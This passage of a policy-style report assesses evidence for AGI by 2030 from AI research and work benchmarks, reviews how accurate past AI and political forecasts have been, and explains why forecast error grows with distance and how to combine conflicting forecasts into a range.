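A test of research judgement is more directly relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, which separated choosing experiments from programming them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

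That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so Claude models probably caught up with the best human attempts only in the summer of 2026. The result also weakens the objection that a shortage of computing power will prevent AI from speeding up research, because better choices get more out of the same chips. But there were only eight tasks, and other people had decided which questions were worth studying.

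### The strongest evidence of gaps

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures whether AI can deliver work that clients would pay for. It gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

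The best AI still fails on most of these projects, which is a serious problem for the view that AGI has already arrived but only weak evidence against AGI by 2030. The ratio of successes to failures rose from about 1/39 to 0.7, which is nearly five doublings in a year. At the same pace, the score would pass 90% in the autumn of 2027. Starting from 21% instead, because one model may be exceptional, moves the date to 2028. These projections rest on only two data points, and the last few projects may be much harder than the rest, but progress could be somewhat slower and still reach 90% by 2030.

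Epoch AI's test of its own office work is harder to reconcile with Todd's argument. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October.

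*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's overall benchmark index. A high benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to a model's usefulness in this office.

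Epoch AI is a small research organisation, so its work may be harder to automate than most. An AI that scores 82% may also save little time if an employee has to find and repair the faulty fifth of a report. But if the two rounds are comparable, the best model's score rose from 65% to 82% within a month, so the remaining shortfall doesn't look like a lasting barrier.

### Work without a checkable answer

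Todd thinks the best argument against his view is that AI will become superhuman at clearly defined tasks such as coding but may remain poor at long, ill-defined work, because developers can't easily reward a model for success that nobody can measure. He estimates that coding ten times as fast would only about double the productivity of an engineer who spends half their time coding. AI would then be an excellent tool, but people would remain the bottleneck.

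80,000 Hours replies that other AI models can grade this kind of work, since recognising a good strategy is easier than inventing one. Hong's results cast doubt on that, because the models rated their own output above better human work. A model trained by such a grader could learn to repeat the grader's mistakes.

A better reply is that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning although the company didn't seem to have trained it for that, and METR found similar rates of progress on its messier tasks, though from a lower starting point. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores also fits, since people judge whether each finished project is good enough. This is still the strongest objection to AGI by 2030, because so much professional work is deciding what a good answer would be.

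### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Todd cites, thinks AI can't do most jobs without continual learning. A new employee may be nearly useless in the first week and very good after a year, but current AI models mostly don't learn from experience this way because their parameters stay fixed after training.

Companies can work around this by giving a model more documents and a longer memory, which may be enough for many jobs. Where it isn't, they need a new method. Negele and colleagues describe research on agents that learn continuously from what they do, but say that making such learning safe and reliable remains a major challenge.

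How likely a solution is depends on how big an advance it requires. Todd says new drivers of progress have appeared every one or two years, and fundamental advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, about once a decade. If continual learning is an advance of the smaller kind, companies will probably have it by 2030. If it needs a fundamental one, and these arrive at random once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in the next four years is

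1 − e^(−4/10) ≈ 0.33

and it would also have to be the right one. More researchers are looking than ever before, which should raise the odds.

### Uneven abilities

AI is far ahead of most people at some things and behind them at others, and the pattern differs between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for maths but 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A job can still need a person if AI is weak at just one part of it.

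The answer also depends on how AGI is defined, as Ethan Mollick's view of the newest models shows. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He still finds it well behind people in some important areas, though he no longer attributes this to simple errors. He also says his definition leaves out most jobs, because they involve more than using a computer.

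The usual reply is that AI keeps improving in its weak areas too. Todd adds that if AI took over much of AI research, many of its remaining weaknesses might disappear at about the same time. That is possible, but it assumes AI can already do the research despite those weaknesses.

### Physical work

Robots still lag behind. Negele and colleagues note that impressive demonstrations often depend on a person operating the robot remotely. Developers now train robots in simulated worlds, which could reduce the need for slow and expensive practice on real machines. Better AI could also speed up robotics research, but someone would still have to manufacture the robots in large numbers.

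This matters little for a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive work. It could matter indirectly if science and industry advance mainly through practical experience, as some sceptics believe. AI that could only think would then affect the world less than we would expect from its test scores.

### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting those products adopted. They expect adoption to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Even if a new system scores well on a test, a hospital has to establish that it is safe, change how staff work and decide who is responsible for errors before relying on it.

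Slow adoption doesn't necessarily count against AGI by 2030, because AGI refers to what AI systems can do, not how widely they are used. AI companies can also adopt their own systems almost immediately, so slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't prevent AI from speeding up AI research.

Slow adoption could still delay AGI in two ways. Some skills may need years of data from real use, which developers can't collect until people use the systems widely. Revenue could also stop growing before it pays for the next round of investment. By 80,000 Hours' figures, revenue has so far grown faster each year, rising threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026 up to the end of September.

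That growth may come from a narrow part of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, including chip design, law and finance. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. If they are right, the benefits of more capable AI will be uneven, and many workplaces may change little even while AI companies' revenue grows quickly.

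Slow diffusion is a very strong objection to forecasts of rapid economic change. Economists' estimates already differ widely. Negele and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add 1.1% to 1.6% to GDP over ten years with forecasts of growth above 10% every year.

### The claim under each definition

The table gives a judgement for each main definition of AGI, based on the evidence above. "By 2030" means by the end of that year, and the judgements assume that no government or agreement between companies slows development much.

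| Definition | "Could arrive by 2030" | "Will probably arrive by 2030" | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Well supported | Defensible | Deciding what software to build, and why |
| AI that matches top scientists at work done on a computer | Well supported | Defensible in mathematics, unproven elsewhere | Fields where answers are slow or costly to check |
| AGI: most economically useful cognitive work | Well supported | Not shown | Ill-defined work and learning on the job |
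| LEAP's 90th-percentile professional | Supported | Not shown | One stubborn occupation is enough to prevent it |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Supported if AI greatly speeds up AI research | Not shown | It has to beat the best people almost everywhere |
| HLMI and FAOL | Weakly supported | No | Physical work, at lower cost than people |
| Transformative AI | Weakly supported | No | Adoption, construction and regulation |

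Negele and colleagues suggest that AI might match top scientists before it can do ordinary office work, because science may offer clearer feedback for training. The contrast between the 2026 proofs and Epoch AI's office tasks fits this idea. So a government that waited for AI to replace its administrators before preparing for AI-designed weapons could be too late.

For HLMI and FAOL to arrive by 2030, AI would have to automate its own research by about 2028, use the results to solve robotics, and produce robots cheap enough to undercut human workers, all within about two years. The evidence above doesn't rule this out, but little of it supports it directly. Transformative AI would also require effects across society by 2030, which existing laws and buildings make unlikely even if the technology is ready.

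Todd calls a forecast overconfident if it puts the chance of AGI, as defined here, before 2030 below 10%, and the evidence supports him. The inputs can probably keep growing for at least two more years, and AI has recently overcome several supposed limits. A forecaster who says AGI will probably arrive by 2030 also has to believe that progress on checkable problems will carry over to most other professional work within four years. The first good sign of that would be a model that meets Epoch AI's staff standard on most of its tasks, and the next would be similar results in offices unrelated to AI.

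## Checking past forecasts and why errors grow over five to twenty years

The claim about 2030 is a forecast four years ahead, but officials planning institutions or infrastructure often need forecasts five to twenty years ahead. The accuracy of past forecasts over similar periods is the best guide to how accurate new ones can be.

There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts have been. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most arguments about this are anecdotal, with optimists listing old forecasts that came true and sceptics listing famous failures. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce a result. Researchers can score old forecasts instead, but Open Philanthropy warns that many are too vague and that the data needed to check others are missing or unreliable.

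### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of AI timelines as a group. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them indicated when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

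The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third said AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the fifteen predictions that had already failed had clustered around the same range. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

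Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, not who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2026, so advisers are likely to meet it again.

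Armstrong then compared the groups by profession. Among predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 47% of those by futurists, 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by everyone else. The groups are small, but they do seem to differ, and those who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic.

All fifteen failed predictions were too early, because until AGI arrives, no prediction of its date can be shown to be too late. If AGI arrives in 2029, every forecast of 2060 will also have been badly wrong, but nobody can count those failures yet. The failed predictions are therefore good evidence that people have been overconfident, but weak evidence that today's predicted dates are too early.

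### Political forecasts over 25 years

The best test of forecasts over decades comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked where borders would change or regions break away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last deadlines passed in 2022.

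They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The last column of the table shows the score for always giving the actual frequency of change as the probability, which nobody could have known in advance.

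| Questions | Years ahead | How often change occurred | Forecasters' average score | Score for quoting the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

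The forecasters' error more than doubled between 5 and 25 years on both subjects. Part of this is because more countries change over a longer period, which makes the questions harder for any method. Comparing the last two columns accounts for this. The forecasters' advantage on borders shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25. On nuclear weapons, it was still about 30% at 25 years.

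Expertise helped on only one subject, nuclear proliferation. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders did no better than non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few simple questions might reproduce the nuclear specialists' judgement, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether outside pressure could stop it.

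The study shows that people can forecast some things more than a few years ahead. But the test favoured the forecasters, because the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers. AI changes quickly, and researchers disagree about what would produce AGI, so forecasts of AGI 25 years ahead are unlikely to be as accurate.

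Even a good score can be luck. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But we saw only one outcome, and Tetlock and colleagues point out that we will never know how high the risk really was.

### What forecasters in 2022 expected of AI

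The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more directly relevant. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions settled by mid-2025.

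The table shows the probabilities that participants had assigned to results that AI later achieved. The figures come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
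| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The medal forecast is the clearest miss. Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, and events they give an 8.6% chance happen about once in 12. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by much more.

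Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, which is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A specialist's optimism therefore isn't a reliable correction for a superforecaster's caution.

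Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, members of both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

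The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### The past eighteen months

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to eighteen months.

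| What was forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
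| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most people's, but progress was still much faster than he predicted. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% can be as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%, so a system with a low score may be much closer to a high score than it seems.

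The LEAP panel made a similar mistake about METR's 80% time horizon. A model almost reached the panel's end-of-2026 forecasts in May, while the survey was still open. The panel's longer forecasts look even more cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The median date for the same 50% chance was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

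The experts also expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only about 1.2 doublings, so the two forecasts together imply a doubling time of two and a half to three years, whereas the horizon had been doubling every few months. Medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly, but the typical expert seems to have expected the trend to slow sharply.

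The largest miss was in mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054, but it seems to have done so roughly 28 years earlier. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert in LEAP's first results gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040.

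That 60% looks good as an answer to a yes-or-no question, with a Brier score of 0.16, but it was much less useful as a forecast of timing. Spread evenly over fifteen years, it is about a 6% chance each year, so an official relying on it would have had little reason to prepare for 2026.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a group where half expected HLMI by 2030, the median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research were mostly right. Mathematics was harder to predict, even for people who follow AI closely. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) drew on a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's FrontierMath score of 24% had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement.

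Bold public predictions, by contrast, have mostly been too fast. Of the five that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, four were too fast and one came true, the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. In 2016, for example, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists then grew. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, and five is far too few to give a meaningful success rate.

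The type of prediction matters more here than the count. Three of the four failed predictions were about work: radiologists becoming obsolete, AI agents joining the workforce, and AI writing 90% of code. The successful one was about a test result. The site also graded Hinton's prediction by how many radiologists had jobs, although the prediction was about performance. So people may have underestimated what AI can do in tests while overestimating how soon it changes workplaces, which is the gap between capability and deployment described in the first section.

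### How AI 2027 has held up

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to score because its authors made many specific predictions. They compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By the summer, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90%.

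These percentages depend heavily on the method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging them, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the later estimate, the group dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that progress sped up.

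The group calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it continued at 60%.

A single percentage also hides errors that cancel out. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The forecasters consider public awareness of AI their biggest error. They had tied that forecast to one survey question, whose results have barely changed, although they think AI has clearly become more prominent.

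*AI 2027* is one of the most accurate forecasts of this period, but its authors graded it themselves, and the events they have graded so far are the less dramatic ones, which mostly extend existing trends. The claim that made it famous, that automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year, has not yet been tested.

### What the recent misses show

When people have underestimated progress on benchmarks, that is only weak evidence that they are also underestimating progress toward AGI. Benchmarks mostly contain problems with checkable answers, which companies find easiest to train for, whereas the main obstacles to AGI identified in the previous section are ill-defined work and learning on the job. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 because mathematics seemed out of reach should now choose a much earlier date, but there is less reason to change a forecast based on the difficulty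 of ill-defined work.

The misses are also less independent than they seem. AI probably improved on FrontierMath, the Mathematical Olympiad and programming tests largely because companies learned to train models on problems whose solutions a computer can check. A forecaster who didn't foresee that advance would have been wrong about all three.

Counting such misses separately can badly distort a forecast. Take an official who gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2032 and thinks that a year of surprisingly good results is twice as likely if AGI is that close. The official should multiply the odds by two:

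(0.30 / 0.70) × 2 ≈ 0.86, which is a probability of 46%

If the official treats mathematics, programming and time horizons as three independent surprises, the odds rise eightfold instead and the probability reaches 77%, but most of that increase comes from counting the same news three times.

A review that includes forecasts with years still to run will overstate the share of misses that were too slow, because those misses show up as soon as AI reaches the predicted level early. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 looked too slow by September 2026. If it had been too fast, nobody could have been sure until 2030. This bias doesn't explain the misses in the 2022 tournament, whose questions had fixed dates.

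Officials also can't find the best forecast of AGI's date by choosing last year's most accurate forecaster. In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity. The same could easily be true of AGI dates, though nobody can test that until AGI arrives.

### Why error grows with distance

#### Small errors in a growth rate multiply

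The simplest reason is compounding. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months over the longer run, and more recently about every four. Suppose a forecaster isn't sure which rate will hold. After t months, the ratio between the two projections is

2^(t/4) / 2^(t/7)

| Time ahead | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
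| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold | 6 |
| 5 years | 380-fold | 33,000-fold | 86 |

Starting from a horizon of one working week, the two projections would reach about eight working years and about 650 working years after five years of growth. After twenty years they would differ by a factor of 55 million, which is too wide a range to be informative.

Forecasts of dates are affected much less. The faster trend reaches the slower trend's five-year level after 34 months, so the 86-fold difference in level corresponds to a difference of about two years in timing. An official deciding when to have a safeguard ready should ask when AI will reach a given level, rather than what level it will reach by a given year. This works only if the forecaster knows which level matters, and nobody knows that for AGI.

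#### Nobody has had any practice

Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts perform poorly when they don't find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out every day, but AGI forecasters have never had a forecast of AGI come true. Experts also do better when a task repeats and when they can break it into parts, and a one-off event like the arrival of AGI makes both difficult.

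Forecasters can practise on smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues caution that someone who is well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. They also point out that there is no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' subject knowledge against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

#### Trends break without warning

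The tournament's results favour extending the current trend, but that method fails when the trend changes. In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell from the old data whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. By Todd's count, new drivers of progress have appeared every one or two years. At that rate, a forecast for next year may have to hold through one such change, but a forecast for 2036 has to hold through five or more, as well as any slowdown from chip shortages.

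Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress by "grind", which takes steady work and money and is fairly predictable, and progress that needs a new insight. To show how unpredictable insight is, they asked in 2012 how anyone would estimate when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. They noted that mathematicians rarely try, and that a forecast would need a much wider range than one for grind. If AGI still needs an insight, forecasters have the further problem of not knowing what the insight is.

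#### AI may speed up its own development

A small uncertainty about this feedback becomes a large one within a few years. In the table below, one unit is the progress made in the first year, and the pace then stays the same or rises by a fixed percentage each year.

| Yearly rise in the pace of progress | Total after 2 years | Total after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 8.2 |
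| 50% | 2.5 | 13.2 |

After two years the three cases are close enough that noisy measurements might not tell them apart. After five, the fastest has produced over two and a half times as much progress as the slowest. Decisions that depend on which case is right tend to come before the data that would settle it. The effect also complicates the models. The AI Futures Project used to assume that AI was not speeding up today's progress, but it dropped that assumption this summer because it was increasingly false.

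#### Forecasts change what people do

Gordon Moore observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies later planned around this observation, and Moore came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts could work the same way, because predicting an early date could attract money and talent that speed up development. Predicting a late date could discourage investment or make governments complacent.

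A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a warning that AGI will arrive in 2029 leads governments to agree on a pause, AGI may not arrive until 2035, and the warning will look wrong even if it would have been right without the pause. The AI Futures Project assumes no such slowdown in its forecasts, so they will be very hard to score if governments step in.

Most of this hardly matters over a year or two, because companies have already ordered the chips and governments have set their budgets. Over ten years, almost everything that affects the outcome can still change, and people who read the forecasts can help change it.

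#### Words and measurements shift

The terms used in a long-range forecast can stop fitting before the forecast can be checked. Even the political study had this problem. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, so the researchers had to ask specifically whether it would declare itself one. AGI is much harder to define. The tournament relies on one philosopher's opinion, and LEAP on a majority of its own panel. By 2040, both could be applying a standard that nobody had in mind when the forecasters answered.

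AI's uneven abilities make this worse. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields are left. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a forecast had come true.

### Which signals deserve the most weight

Sarma and colleagues rank six signals that people use to judge AI timelines. They rate how consistent and independent each signal is, and explain in a note under the ranking that the ratings don't measure how well a signal predicts any particular date. Readers could easily miss the note and take "high" to mean accurate. The last column compares each rating with the record.

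| Signal | RAND's rating | How it compares with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | A steady trend for years, but chip sales now grow more slowly, and it doesn't show how much computing power AGI needs |
| Investment | High | Revenue has so far grown faster than most forecasters expected |
| Direction in which forecasters revise their dates | High | Mostly earlier since 2020, but later during 2025, and forecasters influence each other |
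| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Fair: they describe how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to useful ability |
| Specific dates | Low | Agrees: every AGI date that has passed was wrong, and the 2054 date for mathematics was decades too late |
| Economic forecasts | Low | Too harsh over one or two years, when most people correctly expected little change |

Physical and financial inputs broadly deserve their place above dates in the ranking. Sarma and colleagues note that large technology companies were investing over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, while Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Investment on that scale is good evidence of what companies believe. But the companies that invest the most also make some of the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly because they fear falling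 behind a rival.

The high rating for revisions is the hardest to defend. Sarma and colleagues think the signal is strong because surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all moved to earlier dates. But forecasters influence one another, as discussed above, so these methods are much less independent than they look. A revision also shows only that the previous forecast no longer seems right. The AI Impacts date for full automation moved decades later in 2022 and decades earlier the following year, so anyone who had treated the first revision as a strong signal would have been misled.

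The ranking leaves out direct measurements of what AI can do, which Sarma and colleagues discuss separately. The record suggests that recent measurements should rank high when extrapolated about a year ahead. That method would have beaten the LEAP panel on time horizons, and the 2022 participants didn't clearly beat a similar method. Extrapolating the same measurements five years ahead gives the 86-fold spread worked out above. How much an official should trust a signal therefore depends on how far ahead they need to look, which a single rating can't show.

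## Turning conflicting forecasts into a range and a set of scenarios

Even after weighing the signals, an official will usually still face forecasts that disagree. The official is better off working out a range of probabilities for the year that matters to the decision, then testing the plan against a few scenarios. Picking one forecast discards whatever the others got right, and combining them carelessly can produce a date that nobody believes.

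### Combining probabilities

Suppose two groups of well-informed experts use the same definition of AGI. The fast group puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 60%, and the slow group puts it at 5%. The official decides how likely each group is to be right and uses that as its weight. If w is the fast group's weight,

combined chance = w × 0.60 + (1 − w) × 0.05

A weight of one quarter gives 0.1875, or about 19%. A weight of one half gives 0.325, or about 33%.

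Each extra 10 percentage points of weight for the fast group adds only 5.5 points to the combined chance. To get that chance below 10%, the official would have to weight the fast group at less than about 9%, which is hard to defend if its members know the subject. A briefing can give the range, "19% to 33%, depending on how much weight the fast group deserves", and leave the weights open unless the decision would differ between the two ends of the range.

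The same calculation works on real forecasts if they cover the same event and date. For example, Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Weighting them equally gives at least 35%. The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts for AGI can't be averaged directly this way because their criteria differ. The Metaculus criteria include assembling a model car, while LEAP's include a vote by the panel.

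There is no formula for weighting the forecasts. A forecaster with evidence that others lack deserves more weight, and one with a good record on similar questions deserves somewhat more. Forecasts that share authors or data should not each get full weight, so the AI Futures Project's three methods together should count as little more than one forecast.

Some forecasters average the odds instead of the probabilities. The fast group's odds are 1.5 and the slow group's are about 0.053. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 0.28, which is a probability of 22% instead of 33%. Averaging odds makes sense if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same thing. The simple average fits better if one group is right about how AI works and the other is wrong, as in much of the dispute over AGI. Averaging odds also gives a lot of weight to extremely confident forecasts. If the slow group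 said 0.01%, the result would fall to about 1%, while the simple average would still be 30%.

### Why averaging dates misleads

Many summaries instead average the forecasters' dates, which gives a much worse result. The table extends the invented example to later years.

| AGI by the end of | Fast group | Slow group | Fast group weighted one quarter | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 5% | 19% | 33% |
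| 2035 | 80% | 16% | 32% | 48% |
| 2040 | 85% | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| 2050 | 90% | 42% | 54% | 66% |
| 2060 | 94% | 50% | 61% | 72% |

Suppose the fast group's median is 2029 and the slow group's is 2060. The average of the two medians is about 2045, but a combined forecast that weights the groups equally reaches 50% around 2036. It gives a 33% chance of AGI by 2030 and only an 11% chance that AGI arrives in the 2040s. An official who heard "around 2045" would prepare for one of the less likely periods and overlook the one-in-three chance of AGI by 2030, which matters most for anything that takes years to build.

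Averaging dates also fails when a group thinks AGI may never arrive. A group that gives "never" a 20% chance has no average date, but its probability of AGI by 2030 can still go into the mixture.

### The case for broad timelines

A combined forecast is usually broader than the forecasts that went into it. Some people think that if experts have disagreed for years and the evidence hasn't settled the matter, everyone should hold a similarly wide range of dates rather than take a side. Anyone who holds a narrow range has to believe that many equally informed people, some with knowledge from other fields, are very unlikely to be right.

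Many experts' forecasts are already broad, which supports this argument. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 10% chance of AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. The forecast did not reach 90% until after 2050. It gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have ignored a 65% chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo has since moved these dates earlier.

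Officials can misuse a broad range. One minister may choose whichever date suits the budget and defend it as credible because it falls within the range. Another may wait until the experts agree, which probably won't happen until AGI is very close or has already arrived.

The most serious objection to a wide range is that it can hide evidence. "Some time between 2027 and 2100" was defensible before a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and it still is, so someone who gives only the two ends never has to admit that anything has changed. Deferring to experts can also import their mistakes. Most of the groups in the previous section underestimated recent progress on benchmarks, and an equally weighted mixture of their forecasts will contain some of that error.

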